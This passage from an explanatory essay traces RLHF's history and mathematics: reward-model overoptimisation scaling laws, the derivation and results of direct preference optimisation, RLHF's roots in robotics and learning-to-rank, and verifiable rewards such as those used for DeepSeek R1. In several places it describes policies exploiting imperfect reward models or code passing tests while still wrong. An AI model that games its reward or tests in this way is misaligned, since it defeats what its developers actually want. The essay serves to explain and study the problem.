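where α and β now stand for constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. By d = 4 the whole gain has disappeared, although the smaller model's own score is still going up. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to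 data already in hand.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. Reward models of every size predicted little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not exploit the reward model more than smaller ones did.

At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings, but it agrees with the drawer experiment, in which gentler training delayed the wrong-drawer failures without preventing them. The study's main weakness is that its judge was a neural network similar to the ones being trained, and people probably make different mistakes.

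How far to let a policy move should depend on how much data the reward model has seen, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) better than a typical one. Separately, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information is. The smaller of the two limits applies.

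The first limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. In the most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2 standard deviations and 300,000 allow up to 5.2. The useful KL divergence rises from about 9 to about 13, and a larger divergence adds risk and no benefit. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Neither their study nor Gao's used human judges.

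### Direct preference optimisation

The KL penalty has a mathematical consequence that let developers drop the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the question of which policy is best once the penalty is included. For a given prompt x, the objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

over the responses that π produces. Now take the formula that explained the wrong-drawer failures,

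π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β × (KL divergence of π from π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

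This is the maximum-entropy distribution over paths, except that the starting model supplies a prior, whereas Ziebart and colleagues treated all paths as equally likely before taking the reward into account. Ziegler and colleagues had already written down the formula in 2019 and used it to see how close their policies came to the optimum.

Suppose the starting model gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. Dividing each reward by β and taking the exponential gives 1 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives weights of 0.8 and 1.48, so the best policy chooses A 35 per cent of the time and B 65 per cent.

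Rafailov and colleagues then ran the formula backwards. Anyone who knows the two policies can work out the rewards:

- A: 0.5 × log(0.35/0.8) ≈ −0.41
- B: 0.5 × log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.59

These differ from the original rewards of 0 and 1 because they omit the term β log Z. But their difference is still 1, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z and the term cancels. This avoids computing Z, which would require an infeasible sum over every possible response. Guided cost learning had to estimate a similar sum by repeatedly sampling on a robot.

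The Bradley–Terry loss can therefore refer to the policy itself. If people preferred response y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Minimising it is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The step is larger when the policy's implied rewards currently rank the pair the wrong way round, and when the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

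In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, while PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the same model without PPO training, so the dialogue results are little evidence of how DPO compares with well-tuned PPO.

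DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its policy still implies a reward, which can be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Performance again rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. A quadratic in that distance, d, fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

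### One ancestor or several

The link between the 2017 work and the language models is easy to document. The loss carried over unchanged, and some of the same people were involved. Paul Christiano, the first author in 2017, led the team behind the summarization work and was an author of the 2019 and 2022 papers. Jan Leike, another 2017 author, was one of the two team leaders for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues describe RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games".

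Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to the two 2011 papers on preferences, one of which was aimed at training robot swarms. They add that Christiano and colleagues called their method preference-based reinforcement learning, and that the name "RLHF" came into use for it only around 2021. DPO also has roots in robotics. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 robot-arm control paper by Peters and Schaal for the form of the best policy. Two of Rafailov's coauthors had also worked on earlier methods, Chelsea Finn on guided cost learning and Stefano Ermon on generative adversarial imitation.

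Other parts have different origins. Stiennon and colleagues say that their approach to reward modelling comes from "learning to rank", which search-engine researchers had developed since the late 1980s to order results, later using clicks as evidence of preference. Some of that work also reached robotics through Thorsten Joachims, who trained search engines on clicks and co-wrote the paper in which people corrected Baxter's checkout motions. The pretrained models and the form of KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used came from language research.

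Other researchers had also trained text systems on human judgements by 2019. Kreutzer and colleagues did so for translation in 2018. Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from 2,500 ratings of news summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning in 2019, the same year as Ziegler's paper. Researchers had been applying reinforcement learning to translation and summarisation since about 2015, using automatic scores they knew to be poor. Someone would probably have replaced those scores with a learned reward even without the robot work, though perhaps later.

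Lambert and colleagues start much further back, with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing good and bad outcomes by their probability. They continue through Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasure to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, under which a person whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. The terms "reward" and "reinforcement" came from psychologists who studied how animals learn. RLHF borrows its optimisation methods from control engineering, where engineers usually have a clear definition of success, such as using the least energy.

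Using a reward model means assuming that preferences can be put on a single scale and that the preferences of many people can be added together. Economists have disputed both assumptions for decades, and Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Combining preferences isn't a problem for a robot that learns only from its owner, but it is for a chatbot that learns from 40 contractors and serves millions of people.

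Lambert and colleagues also observe that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, even though both fields learn a reward from people. They attribute this to how developers arrived at RLHF, by engineering a method that worked. That seems right, and it suggests that RLHF descends only partly from reward learning in robotics. The procedure for learning from comparisons passed to language models by way of simulated robots and Atari games. Learning a reward from demonstrations, treating a person's push on the robot as evidence of what they want, and choosing the next question carefully had much less influence. Chatbot developers do use demonstrations, but mainly as examples for the model to copy.

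### Learned rewards since 2025

Inverse reinforcement learning has since attracted more attention from language-model researchers. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar reviewed all of post-training from this point of view in 2025. The algebra behind DPO gives one reason to take this view seriously. For any model π fine-tuned from a starting model π₀, β log(π/π₀) is a reward under which π would be optimal. As with Ng and Russell's inequalities, the reward isn't unique, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the same model optimal. The calculation also doesn't determine β, and it assumes that training reached the optimum, which may not have happened.

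Researchers still disagree about whether a separate reward model helps. DPO is simpler and takes less computation, and a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. But Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that a separate reward lets developers tell whether a failure lies in the goal or in the policy, and keep the goal when a better learning algorithm comes along. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a reward model can score responses no person has seen, so the policy can learn from unlabelled prompts.

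In 2025 Gokul Swamy, J. Andrew Bagnell and colleagues offered an explanation for why the two-stage method often works better in practice. If judging a response is simpler than writing one, a modest amount of data can be enough to train a good judge. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. The advantage should therefore shrink when judging is as hard as writing. Bagnell had earlier worked on maximum margin planning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and the argument resembles the original case for learning a robot's reward instead of copying demonstrated actions, which was that the reward is often simpler to learn.

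For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning skills of its R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly with rewards based on checks a program could run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether code passed its tests. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it expected the model to exploit them over a long training run. It still used learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a program can't check. Checkable rewards can have loopholes too, since code may pass every test and still be wrong. But they don't rely on predictions, which can fail when training leads the model to produce answers unlike those the learned reward was trained on.
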